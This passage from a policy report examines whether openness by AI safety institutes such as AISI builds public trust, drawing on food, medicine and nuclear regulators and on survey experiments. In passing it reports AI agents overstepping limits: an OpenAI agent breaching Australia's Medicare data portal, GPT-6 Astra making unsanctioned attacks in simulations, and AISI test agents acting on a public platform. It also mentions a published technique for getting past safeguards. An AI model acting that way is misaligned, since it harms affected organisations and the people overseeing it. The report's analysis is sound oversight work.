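The same incidents could also make a safety body seem more necessary. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) called AISI "highly effective" in November. They wrote that headlines about AI agents hacking governments and terrorists trying to misuse AI made the decision to found it look shrewder every day. The wider public may see it differently from two commentators who follow AI policy closely.

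### OpenAI and the Australian government

OpenAI also disclosed 19 cases of misbehaviour by its own agents by 16 October 2026, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents...* (2026). Judged only by the number of failures it has published, OpenAI would look very open.

In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the government until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

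Publishing a list of incidents does not make up for failing to warn an affected party in time. That party may need to close a security hole or tell its own users, and it cannot do either until it knows about the breach. AISI handled this part better by contacting GitHub first and publishing within a week.

The delay could damage OpenAI's reputation, because people have reason to doubt its competence if it took months to discover the breach, or its integrity if it knew earlier and kept quiet. The comparison with AISI is also uneven, because AISI was dealing with its own test, which it could stop within an hour.

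### Did the disclosure change trust in AISI?

The general polls had no questions about AISI, so they cannot show how publishing bad news affects trust in it. Even if a British poll showed that trust in AISI fell after August, it would be unclear whether people were reacting to the failure or to AISI's openness about it.

The experiments support only a cautious prediction. People who read AISI's account probably trusted AISI more than they would have if a journalist had broken the story and AISI had refused to comment. That was a real possibility, because its agents had dealt with strangers on a public platform. But they may well have trusted AISI less than people who never heard of the incident did.

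Such a loss of trust is not necessarily bad. Before August, anyone who assumed that AISI always kept its tests under control was trusting it too much, and the report gave them a reason to reconsider. AISI's later posts gave outsiders something to check its promises against. A completed review by METR would let outsiders rely less on AISI's word that it had kept those promises.

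## What happened when food, medicine and nuclear regulators opened up?

AISI's disclosures are too recent to show what years of openness do to public trust. The longest record comes from Britain's Food Standards Agency (FSA), which has made food policy in public since 2000 and has surveyed people's trust in it for almost as long. Most people who know the agency trust it. But the FSA also began with new independence and powers, and its surveys changed too often to form a continuous series. The evidence on regulators of medicines and nuclear power is thinner.

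### Why Britain opened up food regulation

In the 1990s, the Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food looked after both farmers and food safety. Officials insisted that meat was safe during the crisis over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE, or "mad cow disease"), a cattle disease that can kill people who eat infected beef. According to the Health Foundation, the official inquiry later concluded that the government had not lied, but that its campaign to reassure the public was a mistake that left people feeling betrayed.

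*Maff is naff, says survey* (Waugh and Evans, 1998) reported that only 6% of the public thought Britain's Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food (MAFF) was competent, according to research the ministry had commissioned. *Government not trusted on food safety* (Farmers Weekly, 1999) reported another poll, in which most people did not trust the government to tell the truth about issues such as genetically modified food. Yet 86% had confidence in the food they ate, so people seem to have doubted the officials more than the food.

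The FSA opened in April 2000. It worked at arm's length from ministers and could publish advice without their agreement. The National Audit Office's *Improving Service Delivery* (2003), a review by Parliament's spending watchdog, describes how the agency opened up its work:

- Its board met in public about eight times a year, in different parts of the country.
- It published the agendas, papers and minutes of its scientific committees, and appointed 12 lay and non-specialist members to them.
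- It published its research, including the final reports of 225 projects in 2001–02.
- Its scientists gave interviews to explain the agency's advice and what they were still unsure of.

The agency also practised targeted transparency. For example, when it tested chicken for added water, it published details of the brands and companies in its survey.

The board also met in private, holding 42 informal briefing sessions between April 2000 and December 2003, according to Hansard (2003), the official record of Parliament. At eight public meetings a year, it would have met in public only about 30 times in that time. The Government Internal Audit Agency (2026) found that board members still highly value the briefings before public meetings, and advised using them to cover topics in ways that a public meeting doesn't allow. The public can watch the board decide, but can't see everything that shaped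 its members' views. If a safety body opened its meetings, some of its franker discussions would probably move into private too.

### Did trust recover?

No consistent series of trust polls starts before the FSA opened. When an MP asked in 2002 for poll results going back to 1997–98, the minister cited the FSA's own surveys, which began after it opened (Hansard, 2002). In those surveys, trust was about 80% among people who had heard of the agency.

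The table combines results from the National Audit Office, Atkinson's *Quarterly public attitudes tracker* (2010), and three later Food Standards Agency surveys: *Public Attitudes Tracker* (2020), *Food and You 2* (2026) and *Consumer Insights Tracker* (2026).

| Date | Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Confident in the FSA's role in protecting health | Everyone | 50% |
| 2002 | Confident in the FSA's role in protecting health | Everyone | 60% |
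| March 2010 | Confident in the FSA's role in protecting health | Everyone | 63% |
| March 2010 | Gave the FSA 5 or more on a trust scale from 1 to 7 | People who had heard of it | 50% |
| November 2019 | Trust the FSA to do its job | People who had heard of it | 73% |
| May to August 2025 | Trust the FSA to do its job | People who knew something about it | 79% |
| June 2026 | Trust the FSA to do its job | People who knew something about it | 63% |

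Confidence rose by ten points in the agency's first two years and by three more in the next eight. The surveys in 2000 and 2002 each covered more than 3,100 adults, so the early rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

Bryson and Purdon (2010), in *Quarterly Public Attitudes Tracker*, a review of the FSA's polling, suggest that confidence may have risen because more people had heard of the agency. Interviewers put the confidence question to everyone, and most people who had never heard of the FSA gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know. Between 2000 and 2002, the share who had heard of it rose from 58% to 76%. Suppose that 20% of those who had not heard of it still said they were confident in it (an invented figure). Confidence among people who had heard of it would then be:

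- in 2000: (50 − 0.20 × 42) ÷ 58 = 72%
- in 2002: (60 − 0.20 × 24) ÷ 76 = 73%

On that assumption, confidence in the FSA barely rose between 2000 and 2002 among people who knew of it, but many more people knew of it. That would still be an achievement for a new regulator. However, the FSA could have become well known through advertising and food scares without opening its meetings to the public.

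Later results are even harder to compare. In 2008 the FSA moved its trust question to a different survey, and the top of the scale changed from "an organisation I trust" to "an organisation I trust completely". The share of people who trusted the agency fell from about 60% to about 50%, and Bryson and Purdon think the new wording was the main reason. Adding "completely" seems to have changed the result by as much as the FSA's first two years did. The 2025 and June 2026 figures also come from different surveys, so the 16-point gap between them isn't good evidence that trust collapsed. The 2026 survey had already recorded 60% in April and 64% in May.

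Even so, trust in the people who oversee British food probably recovered rather than merely levelling off. Before the FSA, hardly anyone called the ministry competent, but within a year of the agency's opening, half the public had confidence in it. The questions differed, but wording alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. Trust in the government as a whole remained low. In Ipsos' *Trust In The Government Low*, a large survey of British attitudes to risk conducted in the FSA's early years, only about a third of people trusted the government to tell the truth about climate change, radioactive waste or GM food.

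The public's mood about government has still affected trust in the Food Standards Agency (FSA), though. *Understanding Consumer Trust in the FSA and Food System*, the agency's study with the pollster Ipsos, describes a fall in trust in the agency between late 2022 and mid-2023, when trust in government was also falling. Trust in the FSA later rose again. The agency held its board meetings in public throughout, so a change in that policy can't explain either the fall or the recovery. Openness may have made the fall smaller, but there was no closed food agency to compare it with.

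### Who paid attention?

Very few members of the public watched the Food Standards Agency's board meetings. Krebs (2005), the agency's first chairman, wrote that 50 to 100 observers usually attended and that another 1,800 watched the March 2005 meeting online, or about one in every 30,000 people in Britain.

News coverage of the agency's warnings reached far more people. In August 2001, a manufacturer recalled a baby milk after tests found the bacteria that cause botulism, an illness that can cause paralysis. The National Audit Office found that the ten newspapers that covered the story that day all quoted the FSA and treated it as an impartial source. Some headlines were alarming, such as "Poison alert over baby food", but the articles reported the agency's advice accurately. The FSA estimated the potential audience at 17.8 million.

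The people who followed the agency closely, mostly from consumer groups, the food industry and research institutions, told the auditors that they valued its annual meeting for outsiders but found it hard to tell whether they had influenced any decisions. In 2005, 125 organisations and individuals gave their views to an independent review of the FSA's first five years, and most thought the agency had kept its promises, according to Krebs. But the review also found that the FSA's support for GM food and its attacks on organic produce had caused a widespread loss of confidence in its judgement and independence, according to The Independent's *Food watchdog is 'biased against organic food', says its own review*. The paper's Sunday edition had long made the same criticism, but the review was otherwise sympathetic to the FSA. Open meetings let people see the FSA's position on GM food, but gave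 those who thought it biased no reason to trust it more.

The wider public still knows little about the Food Standards Agency (FSA). In a recent FSA survey, 8% of people said they knew a lot about it, 50% knew a little, and 32% had heard of it but knew nothing more. Opinions of its independence were mixed from the start. In 2002, a third of the public thought the FSA's information was independent and unbiased, while 28% thought it reflected the government's views and 23% the food industry's. In November 2019, after almost 20 years of public board meetings, 55% of those who had heard of the agency agreed that it was open and honest, and 70% agreed that it was working on their behalf.

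In 2025, 78% were confident that the FSA was committed to communicating openly about food risks, and 79% trusted it to do its job. As in other surveys, a good overall impression of the agency may explain both answers.

### What else changed

The Food Standards Agency has said that its independence, openness and honesty about risk helped restore consumers' confidence. The agency began with all three, as well as a legal duty to put consumers first and powers over the local authorities that enforce food law, so a rise in trust can't be attributed to any one of them.

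Food also became safer in some ways. The share of British chickens on sale that carried salmonella fell from about 20% in 2000 to an average of 5.8% by June 2001. The FSA ran television advertisements on kitchen hygiene too. Fewer illnesses or the advertisements could have led people to trust the agency, and so raised its poll ratings, even if they didn't know that it published its minutes.

Changes outside government may also have raised trust in food. By 2003, Britons had the highest confidence in food safety among people in six European Union countries, according to a Norwegian study that Krebs cites. In *Recuperating from BSE* (2006), Wales, Harvey and Warde ask how this happened in the country where Europe's worst food crisis began. They argue that the FSA's creation and supermarkets' growing control over their suppliers together gave trust in food a new basis. A shopper who trusted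 a supermarket's checks might have felt better about food regulation too.

A recovery is also more likely because governments tend to open up regulators after a scandal, when trust is unusually low. Trust often rises as the scandal fades from the news, whatever the new regulator does. A before-and-after comparison includes that rise in the reform's apparent effect.

Later events make the rest of the FSA's record harder to interpret. The agency's *Our history* reports that it lost responsibility for nutrition in England and Wales in 2010, and that the discovery of horsemeat in products sold as beef shook consumers' confidence in 2013. The agency responded by setting up a food crime unit and improving its intelligence on fraud. The 73% who trusted it in 2019 were therefore judging an agency that had different duties and had been through a major scandal.

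### Raw data about medicines

Löfstedt, Way and colleagues (2016) report in *Transparency of medicines data and safety issues* that most of the European Medicines Agency's new transparency policies since 2010 have put scientific information online or given outsiders access to the data behind its decisions, which the agency expected to build public trust. In *Transparency in Europe*, Bouder, Löfstedt and colleagues point out that European regulators were releasing clinical trial data and other safety information without a systematic review of how the policy worked.

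Regulators were proposing to publish periodic safety update reports, which drug companies send them to keep them informed of possible side effects. Löfstedt and Way (2016), in *Transparency and trust in the European pharmaceutical sector*, tested how the public might react by showing raw data from one of these reports to 200 people in face-to-face interviews in Britain and the Netherlands. The interviewees were shocked and became more worried, and many said they would reconsider taking their medicines and seek further advice.

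Such data can alarm people even when a drug is harmless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people take a drug for a year and that two in every 1,000 people their age have a heart attack each year. About 20,000 of them will have a heart attack while taking the drug, even if it has no effect on the heart. Someone reading a long list of heart attacks can't tell whether it is longer than expected without knowing the number of users and the usual rate of heart attacks, and they probably also need someone to explain the comparison.

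Löfstedt and Way call publishing data without an explanation "fishbowl" transparency and argue that regulators should combine openness with evidence-based communication about a drug's benefits and risks. The reactions they found support this advice, since a patient who stops taking a necessary medicine may come to harm. Those reactions are weaker evidence about trust because, as in the vaccine experiments, people could become warier of a product and still think well of the authority that told them about it. Few patients would look up a safety report on their own anyway.

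A safety body could make the same mistake by publishing raw transcripts from its tests. Readers would see an AI model explaining how to make a poison, but would not know how many attempts it took or whether the instructions would work. Independent researchers could use the transcripts to check the body's conclusions, so there is a case for giving them the full transcripts and the public a version with an explanation.

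### Nuclear power and rejected drugs

Japan founded its Nuclear Regulation Authority in 2012, after the Fukushima disaster, and the authority broadcasts its meetings. The previous regulator had been part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, so openness came with independence, as in Britain. Even a perfect series of polls therefore couldn't separate the effects of the two, which is also the problem with the FSA's polls. Arguments over whether to restart Japan's reactors would make the results even harder to interpret, since someone might distrust the authority simply because they oppose nuclear power.

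In 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration began publishing the letters in which it turns down new drugs. The agency already had its powers, so in that respect the policy is a better test of openness than the founding of a new regulator. But that year also brought a new president and bitter disputes about vaccines, which could easily have affected trust in health agencies more than the letters did. Drug companies, investors and specialist journalists are also much more likely than patients to read the letters.

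### What histories can add to experiments

A change in trust at one regulator could have many causes. A fairer test would compare similar regulators that opened up at different times. In an invented example, trust rises from 50% to 60% at a regulator that opened its meetings, and from 50% to 57% at a similar one that kept them closed. The best estimate of the effect of openness would then be three percentage points, not ten. It would be difficult to find two regulators similar enough for this comparison.

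Comparing different kinds of regulator is easier but less reliable. In *Trust and Distrust in Regulatory Governance*, Maggetti, Papadopoulos and Guaschino (2023) bring together several studies of food, finance and data protection. Regulators' legal duties to be transparent, be accountable and involve outsiders varied considerably, with food regulators having the fewest and data protection regulators the most. Yet in a survey of 5,765 people in six countries, trust differed only slightly between the three sectors, and data protection regulators scored highest.

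In focus groups in the same six countries, people consistently said that transparency, expertise and integrity make a regulator trustworthy. They may value openness without knowing which regulators practise it. Laws also don't show how open a regulator is in practice, and the three sectors differ in many other ways, so Maggetti and colleagues' comparison can't rule out that openness affects trust. But the comparison does make it unlikely that new legal duties alone would greatly increase trust in a regulator.

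The FSA's history is more useful for judging whether openness damages trust. In some experiments, people who read how officials had argued or made hard choices trusted them less. Yet after 25 years of public board meetings, most people who know the FSA still trust it. The harm may have been small because so few people watched. A safety body that held dull, technical meetings in public would probably neither lose much trust nor directly gain much.

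Historical cases can also show changes in the regulator's own behaviour, which experiments can't capture because the researchers decide how the officials in the story behave. An agency that knows it will have to publish its findings may work differently from the start. In 2001, farmers burned cattle on huge pyres during a foot-and-mouth epidemic, and the smoke could have contaminated milk with dioxins, which are toxic chemicals. The FSA wrote to 30,000 farmers near the pyres about the risk before it had tested any milk, and consumer groups praised it. During the BSE crisis, officials had reassured people while the science was still uncertain. The FSA's commitment to openness may explain the difference, although an agency independent of ministers and farming interests might have sent the same letters even without that commitment.

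## Does trust in the overseer carry over to AI?

Britons in the 1990s trusted their food more than the officials who oversaw it, and the Covid-19 vaccine experiments showed that trust in an authority can rise while acceptance of a product falls. The argument that an open safety body will make people trust AI holds only if trust in the overseer and trust in the technology rise together.

*Measuring citizen trust in regulatory agencies* presents this kind of trust transfer as normal, stating that trust in regulators strengthens trust in the sectors they regulate. An older view links regulation with distrust. Someone who learns that inspectors visit every amusement park may feel safer on the rides, or may start to suspect that the rides are dangerous.

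### Disclosures about hospitals and nuclear plants

*Regulators as guardians of trust?* (Grimmelikhuijsen, de Vries and Bouwman, 2024) reports the closest test outside AI, a Dutch experiment on targeted transparency with 5,303 people. The researchers framed a regulator's disclosures about firms in 12 different ways and covered consumer rights, healthcare safety and nuclear plant safety. They measured trust in the regulated sector rather than in the regulator.

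In general, the disclosures slightly raised trust in the sectors. The size of the effect depended on the sector and the framing. This suggests that publishing test results will not scare the public away from AI, but it offers little evidence that doing so would raise trust much.

The gain could be very small. If half of the 5,303 people had read a disclosure, even a difference of 0.08 standard deviations would have had about an 80% chance of being statistically significant.

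The differences between sectors also make it hard to say what would happen with AI, which has something in common with all three. A chatbot misleading a customer about a refund is a matter of consumer rights, and a chatbot misreading a patient's symptoms is a matter of healthcare safety. A model that could help someone make a weapon is more like a nuclear plant, because an accident would be rare and terrible and people can't judge the risk from their own experience. An average across Dutch sectors does not predict how people would react to any of these.

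The experiment also does not isolate trust transfer, because a disclosure about hospitals gives readers new information that could change their trust in hospitals whatever they think of the inspectorate. To isolate transfer, researchers would have to change people's trust in the regulator without telling them anything new about the sector, for example by describing how the regulator protects its inspectors from political pressure. Any resulting rise in trust in hospitals could only have come through the change in trust in the regulator.

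Transfer would also weaken an effect that is already small. In the earlier invented example, a report that 5% of the public read raised average trust in a safety body by 0.015 standard deviations. Suppose that people pass on a third of any change in their trust in the body to AI. Average trust in AI would then rise by

0.015 × 1/3 = 0.005 standard deviations,

which no ordinary poll could detect. News coverage or a label on a product could reach more people, so the result applies only to trust that readers of the report pass on.

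### Rules that rely on promises

A safety body without legal powers depends on companies to cooperate. *Varieties of regulatory regimes and their effect on citizens' trust in firms* (Maman and colleagues, 2023) gives some idea of how that affects trust. It reports two experimental surveys on financial technology, with 1,195 people in total. The surveys compared traditional regulation, in which the state sets and enforces the rules, with lighter kinds that leave part of the work to firms or other private actors.

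People trusted a firm less under lighter kinds of regulation, unless trust in the regulator was high. In that case, trust in the firm rose even if the regulator relied on firms' pledges to behave well. Maman and colleagues conclude that governments that want to lighten the regulatory burden should first make regulators more trustworthy.

This result is the most encouraging one for supporters of safety bodies, because companies share information with AISI voluntarily, much as firms make pledges. If it carries over to AI, a safety body's reputation matters most where the rules are weakest. But a company could then also benefit from the reputation of a body that can't make it keep its promises. A customer who trusts the company because of the body is right to do so only if the body would notice a broken promise and act on it.

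Customers of a financial app also mostly risk their own money, and can move it elsewhere if they have doubts. People targeted by a fraudster who uses an AI model never chose that model, so a reputable overseer may reassure them less.

### Labels on AI products

Labels give people a shortcut when they won't read a full report. In *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) describe the organisations that award labels as "trust surrogates", because a customer who cannot assess a product can rely on the organisation instead. They tested the idea in Switzerland, before most people had much experience of chatbots, in 12 interviews and then a survey of 302 adults.

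They used the Digital Trust Label, which a non-profit foundation had already developed for digital services in general. Companies apply voluntarily, and outside auditors check the service against 35 criteria on security, data protection, reliability and fair treatment of users. The label lasts three years, with two audits in that time.

Each participant chose one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music recommendations, route planning or price comparison). They rated from 0 to 100 how much they would trust the AI and how willing they would be to use it. They then learned about the label and rated the same two uses again, assuming the AI had received it. The last column of the table divides each change by the standard deviation of the first ratings.

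| Rating | Without the label | With the label | Change | Change in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes, trust | 49.37 | 58.49 | +9.12 | 0.30 |
| High stakes, willingness to use | 52.89 | 61.30 | +8.41 | 0.26 |
| Low stakes, trust | 66.72 | 73.29 | +6.57 | 0.27 |
| Low stakes, willingness to use | 71.54 | 76.15 | +4.60 | 0.18 |

Scharowski and colleagues report larger effect sizes, up to 0.51, because they measure the average change against how much the changes varied between people. If it is measured against the variation in people's first ratings instead, the effect on trust is about 0.3 standard deviations, close to the effect on trust in the regulator in the Dutch experiment on three regulators. People trusted AI with the label in high-stakes uses less than AI without the label in low-stakes uses.

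The design probably exaggerates the effect. Between the two ratings, participants said how important the label's criteria were to them and whether a label would make them more likely to accept an AI system's decision. Many who had just said it would would feel inconsistent giving the same rating as before. The study had no comparison group that rated the AI twice without hearing about the label. It also did not vary who awarded the label, so it can't show whether trust in that organisation made the difference. Interviewees did say they wanted an independent organisation with no financial ties to the companies.

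A newer German study, Pfeuffer's *Instilling (Dis-)Trust in AI Products* (2025), tested labels that can give a product a poor rating as well as a good one. Its 102 participants, whose average age was about 27, saw a hypothetical smart fridge and voice assistant labelled as having a low, intermediate or high level of data security and privacy. Trust rose with each level and anxiety about the product fell, and participants would pay more for a product with a better label.

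Before seeing any label, participants trusted the products about as much as they later trusted those with an intermediate label. A low label therefore reduced trust and a high label raised it. This is evidence for calibrated trust, which the Swiss study could not provide because its label had no failing grade. But Pfeuffer's test was easy because everyone saw several levels and could compare them directly. A shopper usually sees one product at a time and may not know how many grades exist.

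### What people look for in an AI company

Labels combine many qualities into one mark. In *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025) studied such qualities separately with a vignette experiment, in which people judge short descriptions whose details the researchers vary. The descriptions covered five features of a company that makes AI: its transparency, its benevolence, the standards it followed, its reliability and the quality of its data. Each feature had three levels, which allows for 243 different companies.

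Transparency and benevolence affected trust most. People preferred companies that explained their technology clearly, asked for the public's views and acted on them. Following national or international standards also helped. Technical performance and data quality mattered less. The researchers think this is because participants assumed the technology worked well enough for their limited use of it.

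The result for standards suggests that outsiders can contribute to trust in a company. But safety bodies mostly publish technical findings, and technical qualities affected trust least. A user who already assumes a chatbot works may have little interest in a report on its error rate. People may care more about whether a model could help a criminal, which is a different kind of risk.

The companies in the experiment could also gain trust through their own openness, without a safety body. But participants only had to accept the description of each company as true, whereas real companies describe themselves, and people have reason to doubt what they say. A safety body could help by confirming that a company's account of its technology is accurate, but the vignettes did not test that.

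### Information against existing attitudes

Governments that use AI have tried to win trust by explaining their ethical safeguards. Kleizen, van Dooren and Verhoest, in *Governmental AI projects and perceived trustworthiness*, report two survey experiments on whether a government can convince citizens that a particular AI project is trustworthy. They started from the European Union's expert guidelines on trustworthy AI. Information about ethical safeguards had little effect, and people's existing attitudes, such as their general opinion of AI, mattered more.

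Experiments with a Dutch police system had a much more positive result. The police use an automated tool to help people who want to report online fraud, and Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues (2025) built a mock version of it for *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems*. Participants entered a fraud case and received a recommendation on whether to file a report, followed by an explanation that differed between groups. According to *Trust in algorithmic recommendations* (2021), an early summary of the research, everyone received the same recommendation, so differences in trust had to come from the explanation.

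In the first experiment, with 717 people, some learned how the system had reached its recommendation, some learned the reasons for it, and some learned both. Each of these explanations raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. A second experiment, with 1,005 people, tested explanations that told people what to do to get the result they wanted. Nieuwenhuizen and colleagues conclude that explanations work in any form, perhaps because people appreciate the government's effort to explain.

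The results probably differ partly because participants who received the police explanations had just described a fraud and wanted to know why the system gave them a certain answer. Information about a project's safeguards is less relevant to people's immediate concerns, and those who already dislike AI in government can easily dismiss it. A safety body's report on a new model is more like the safeguards information, since hardly any reader will have a personal problem that the report helps to solve.

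Explanations may also do less to increase trust among people who have their own grounds for judging a recommendation. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen, in *Just Like I Thought*, gave Dutch police officers recommendations from a mock system for predictive policing, which uses data to suggest where or how to act. Explanations did not affect the officers' trust. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition.

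This is partly reassuring, because experienced officers can catch a faulty recommendation. But Selten and colleagues point out that if officers follow a fair system only when they already agree with it, it will do little to correct their biases. Experts could show the same motivated scepticism towards a safety body's findings, however well it explains them.

### What people say would reassure them

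Surveys that simply ask people what would reassure them get much higher figures. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), carried out with the Alan Turing Institute, surveyed 3,513 UK residents in October and November 2024. It asked what, if anything, would make them more comfortable with the use of AI, and let them choose several answers.

Laws and regulations would make 72% of respondents more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in the previous survey two years earlier. A procedure for appealing against decisions made by AI would make 65% more comfortable, and 61% would be more comfortable with information on how an AI system had reached a decision about them. NatCen, the research organisation that provided the survey's panel, reports that people across political orientations wanted laws.

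These percentages show how many people expect to feel better, but not how much better. A large majority can sincerely say that something would help even if it would help them only a little. In the Swiss label study, 70.9% of participants said they would be more likely to accept a decision by an AI system if it had a label, but average trust in high-stakes uses rose by only about nine points out of 100. If only those 70.9% had changed their ratings, their average increase would have been about 13 points (9.12 ÷ 0.709 = 12.9).

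People may also ask for laws because they are worried about AI, and passing the laws might not remove the worry. Between the two British surveys, the share of people concerned about using AI to assess welfare claims rose from 44% to 59%. Concern about the other uses covered in both surveys also rose, as did demand for laws. The two samples differed in composition, so the exact size of these changes is uncertain, but the pattern fits growing anxiety at least as well as it fits a public that would trust AI once laws were passed.

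In a separate question in the same survey, 88% thought it important that the government or regulators, and not just private companies, could stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. AISI does not have this power, so some of the 72% may have had in mind a kind of protection that publishing research cannot provide.

The answers on explanations agree better with the experiments. Only 8% of respondents thought accuracy was more important than an explanation when an AI system makes a decision. This may help explain why every type of explanation raised trust in the police system. It is also concerning, because a fluent explanation can accompany a wrong answer.

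### Welcoming AI without trusting its overseers

Trust in government can even go with support for restricting AI. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) analysed a nationally representative American survey from 2023 in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*. People who trusted the government more were more likely to support regulation of AI, from slowing its development to banning some systems. People who trusted AI companies or AI itself were less likely to support such restrictions.

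These are correlations, and the survey predates the change of president that affected which party's voters trust the government on AI. Still, they suggest that many people who trust an overseer trust it to restrain the technology. If a safety body became more popular, the public might become more willing to accept a ban it recommended, without liking AI any better. Bullock and colleagues also cite research from Singapore that linked people's acceptance of autonomous AI systems to their trust in the government to regulate. The relationship may therefore differ between countries or kinds of AI.

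The alternative to trust transfer is the substitution pathway, in which people turn to AI because they distrust human officials. Flanders and Nungsari cite Maria Molina and Shyam Sundar's study of content moderation on social media, in which people who distrusted other humans tended to trust AI more. For example, someone who believes that human moderators delete posts for political reasons might well prefer AI moderation.

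Flanders and Nungsari used World Values Survey data from 40,960 people in 24 countries. Among those with an opinion, 57.4% thought AI was good for humanity. The researchers sorted respondents into 11 groups by their values and social position, without using their views on AI, then compared how favourably each group saw AI.

The most favourable group, at 62.2%, consisted of secular people with liberal views on private life and relatively weak confidence in institutions, the media and experts. The group labelled "institution-trusting civic joiners" was slightly below average, at 56.4%. If trust in institutions simply carried over to AI, the second group should have been more favourable than the first.

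Comparisons between individuals support transfer instead. Flanders and Nungsari also divided the countries into three groups. In the two larger groups, of ten countries each, people who saw their institutions as competent and honest tended to view AI more favourably than others in their country did, after the researchers adjusted for differences in other values. Transfer and substitution could both occur, in different people, and partly cancel out in a national average.

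Neither pattern explains much of the variation in opinions of AI. The 11 groups accounted for only 0.7% of it, and their membership changed considerably when the researchers altered their method. General optimism about science and technology was the strongest predictor. The survey asked whether AI is good or bad for humanity, which is a different question from whether people would depend on it. For example, someone who expects AI to cure diseases might still refuse to let it decide on a mortgage.

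Flanders and Nungsari propose an experiment that could separate the two accounts. Researchers would tell every participant about an AI system with the same abilities, but vary which institution uses it, who owns it, who benefits and how much humans oversee it. Adding a statement that a government safety body had tested the system would directly test the argument for safety bodies. If substitution is common, the statement should raise trust in the system least among people who distrust the government, and might even lower it for some of them.

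### When the name reassures more than the findings

If trust in a safety body does carry over to AI, people may trust systems that don't deserve it. AISI does not certify any system as safe, but a company could announce that AISI had tested its new model. That would be true whether the model resisted every attack or its safeguards failed within an hour. If the announcement raised trust by nine points in both cases, as the Swiss label did for high-stakes uses, people would trust AI more but be no better at telling the two kinds of model apart.

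Several of the experiments suggest that people respond to a sign of oversight without looking closely at what it covers. In the Swiss survey, only 55.3% of participants agreed that the label addressed their concerns about AI, yet average trust rose in every use the researchers tested. Some interviewees noticed that the label included no measure of how often the AI was right, and warned that this could lead to "blind trust". Only two of the 12 interviewees thought the "fair user interaction" criterion covered what they had expected. In Pfeuffer's study, written labels produced more trust than graphical ones, although both gave the same three levels of security and privacy.

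A careful disclaimer in a technical report may not help the people most likely to misunderstand a company's announcement, because they are the least likely to read the report. The interviewees in Switzerland wanted to know who had done the checking, what criteria they had used and how they had weighed them. A safety body could ask companies that mention its tests to state in the same place which risks the body examined and what it found. A company with a poor result would have good reason to refuse, and a body that relies on companies to grant access voluntarily might hesitate to insist.

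A missing label can also mislead people. Pfeuffer's participants placed intermediate trust in unlabelled products, although they knew nothing about the products' security. Similarly, someone who has heard that the government tests advanced AI could assume that a new chatbot has met some basic standard, even if no safety body has examined it.

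## How open are AI safety bodies, and what do they hold back?

As of late 2026, the British safety body publishes new work every few weeks, while the American one has stopped publishing its research. Neither can force a company to hand over a model, so what the public learns from them also depends on the companies and other parts of government.

### What AISI publishes

AISI published about 40 blog posts between February and October 2026. Many summarise research, such as an analysis of 177,000 tools built for AI agents, and others announce grants or partnerships. In December 2025 the institute published its first Frontier AI Trends Report, which draws on two years of tests to explain to non-specialists how AI is changing.

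AISI also gives away software. In April 2024 it released Inspect, its program for testing AI models, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use it. In 2026 AISI added tools that help evaluators follow what an AI agent did during a test and decide when a test has run long enough. The software lets outsiders run similar tests and compare their results with AISI's, though it doesn't include assessments of any model.

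Results for named models are rarer. In 2026 AISI published tests of the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In September it reported that another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, made unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. It also found that two models anyone can download, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Independent researchers could repeat the tests on those two, but not on a model that only AISI and its maker can access.

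AISI says it shares "many" of its tools and findings, but its blog doesn't list the rest. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities, far more than the blog describes. In its 2026 posts, AISI doesn't report how much any named chatbot could help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, although it set out to test for that danger. A reader can't tell whether AISI found nothing alarming, found something and kept it secret, or didn't run the test.

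AISI does not seem to withhold findings just because they could be dangerous. In February 2026 it described an automated technique for getting past the safeguards of the best-defended AI systems, which an attacker could presumably use too. AISI explained in 2024 how it selects models for testing, but its blog lists no similar account of how it selects results for publication.

### Who controls AISI's access

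AISI has no legal power to demand a model. It relies on voluntary arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that changing this would take legislation.

The weakness of these arrangements became obvious in September 2026. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until American agencies had tested them. Ross Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reports that a senior US official explained the request to Politico by saying "they're American companies" and that the US had the same policy for every new frontier model. Neither company answered Kelly's request for confirmation. This was the second time that month that Anthropic had not submitted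 a model to AISI.

Access resumed after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI still had some material in the meantime, since it published its results on GPT-6 Astra on 28 September. But a delay of a few weeks can be enough for a model to reach customers before AISI can get a flaw fixed.

Someone who trusts AISI to check new models before release therefore also relies on the companies' goodwill and on a foreign government. This dependence could also affect what AISI publishes. A company whose model did badly in a published test might be slower to offer the next one, and AISI's staff know this. There is no public evidence that they have softened a report for this reason, but outsiders would struggle to tell if they had.

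### How CAISI stopped publishing

CAISI seemed to be expanding in the spring of 2026. In May, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI, and had updated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

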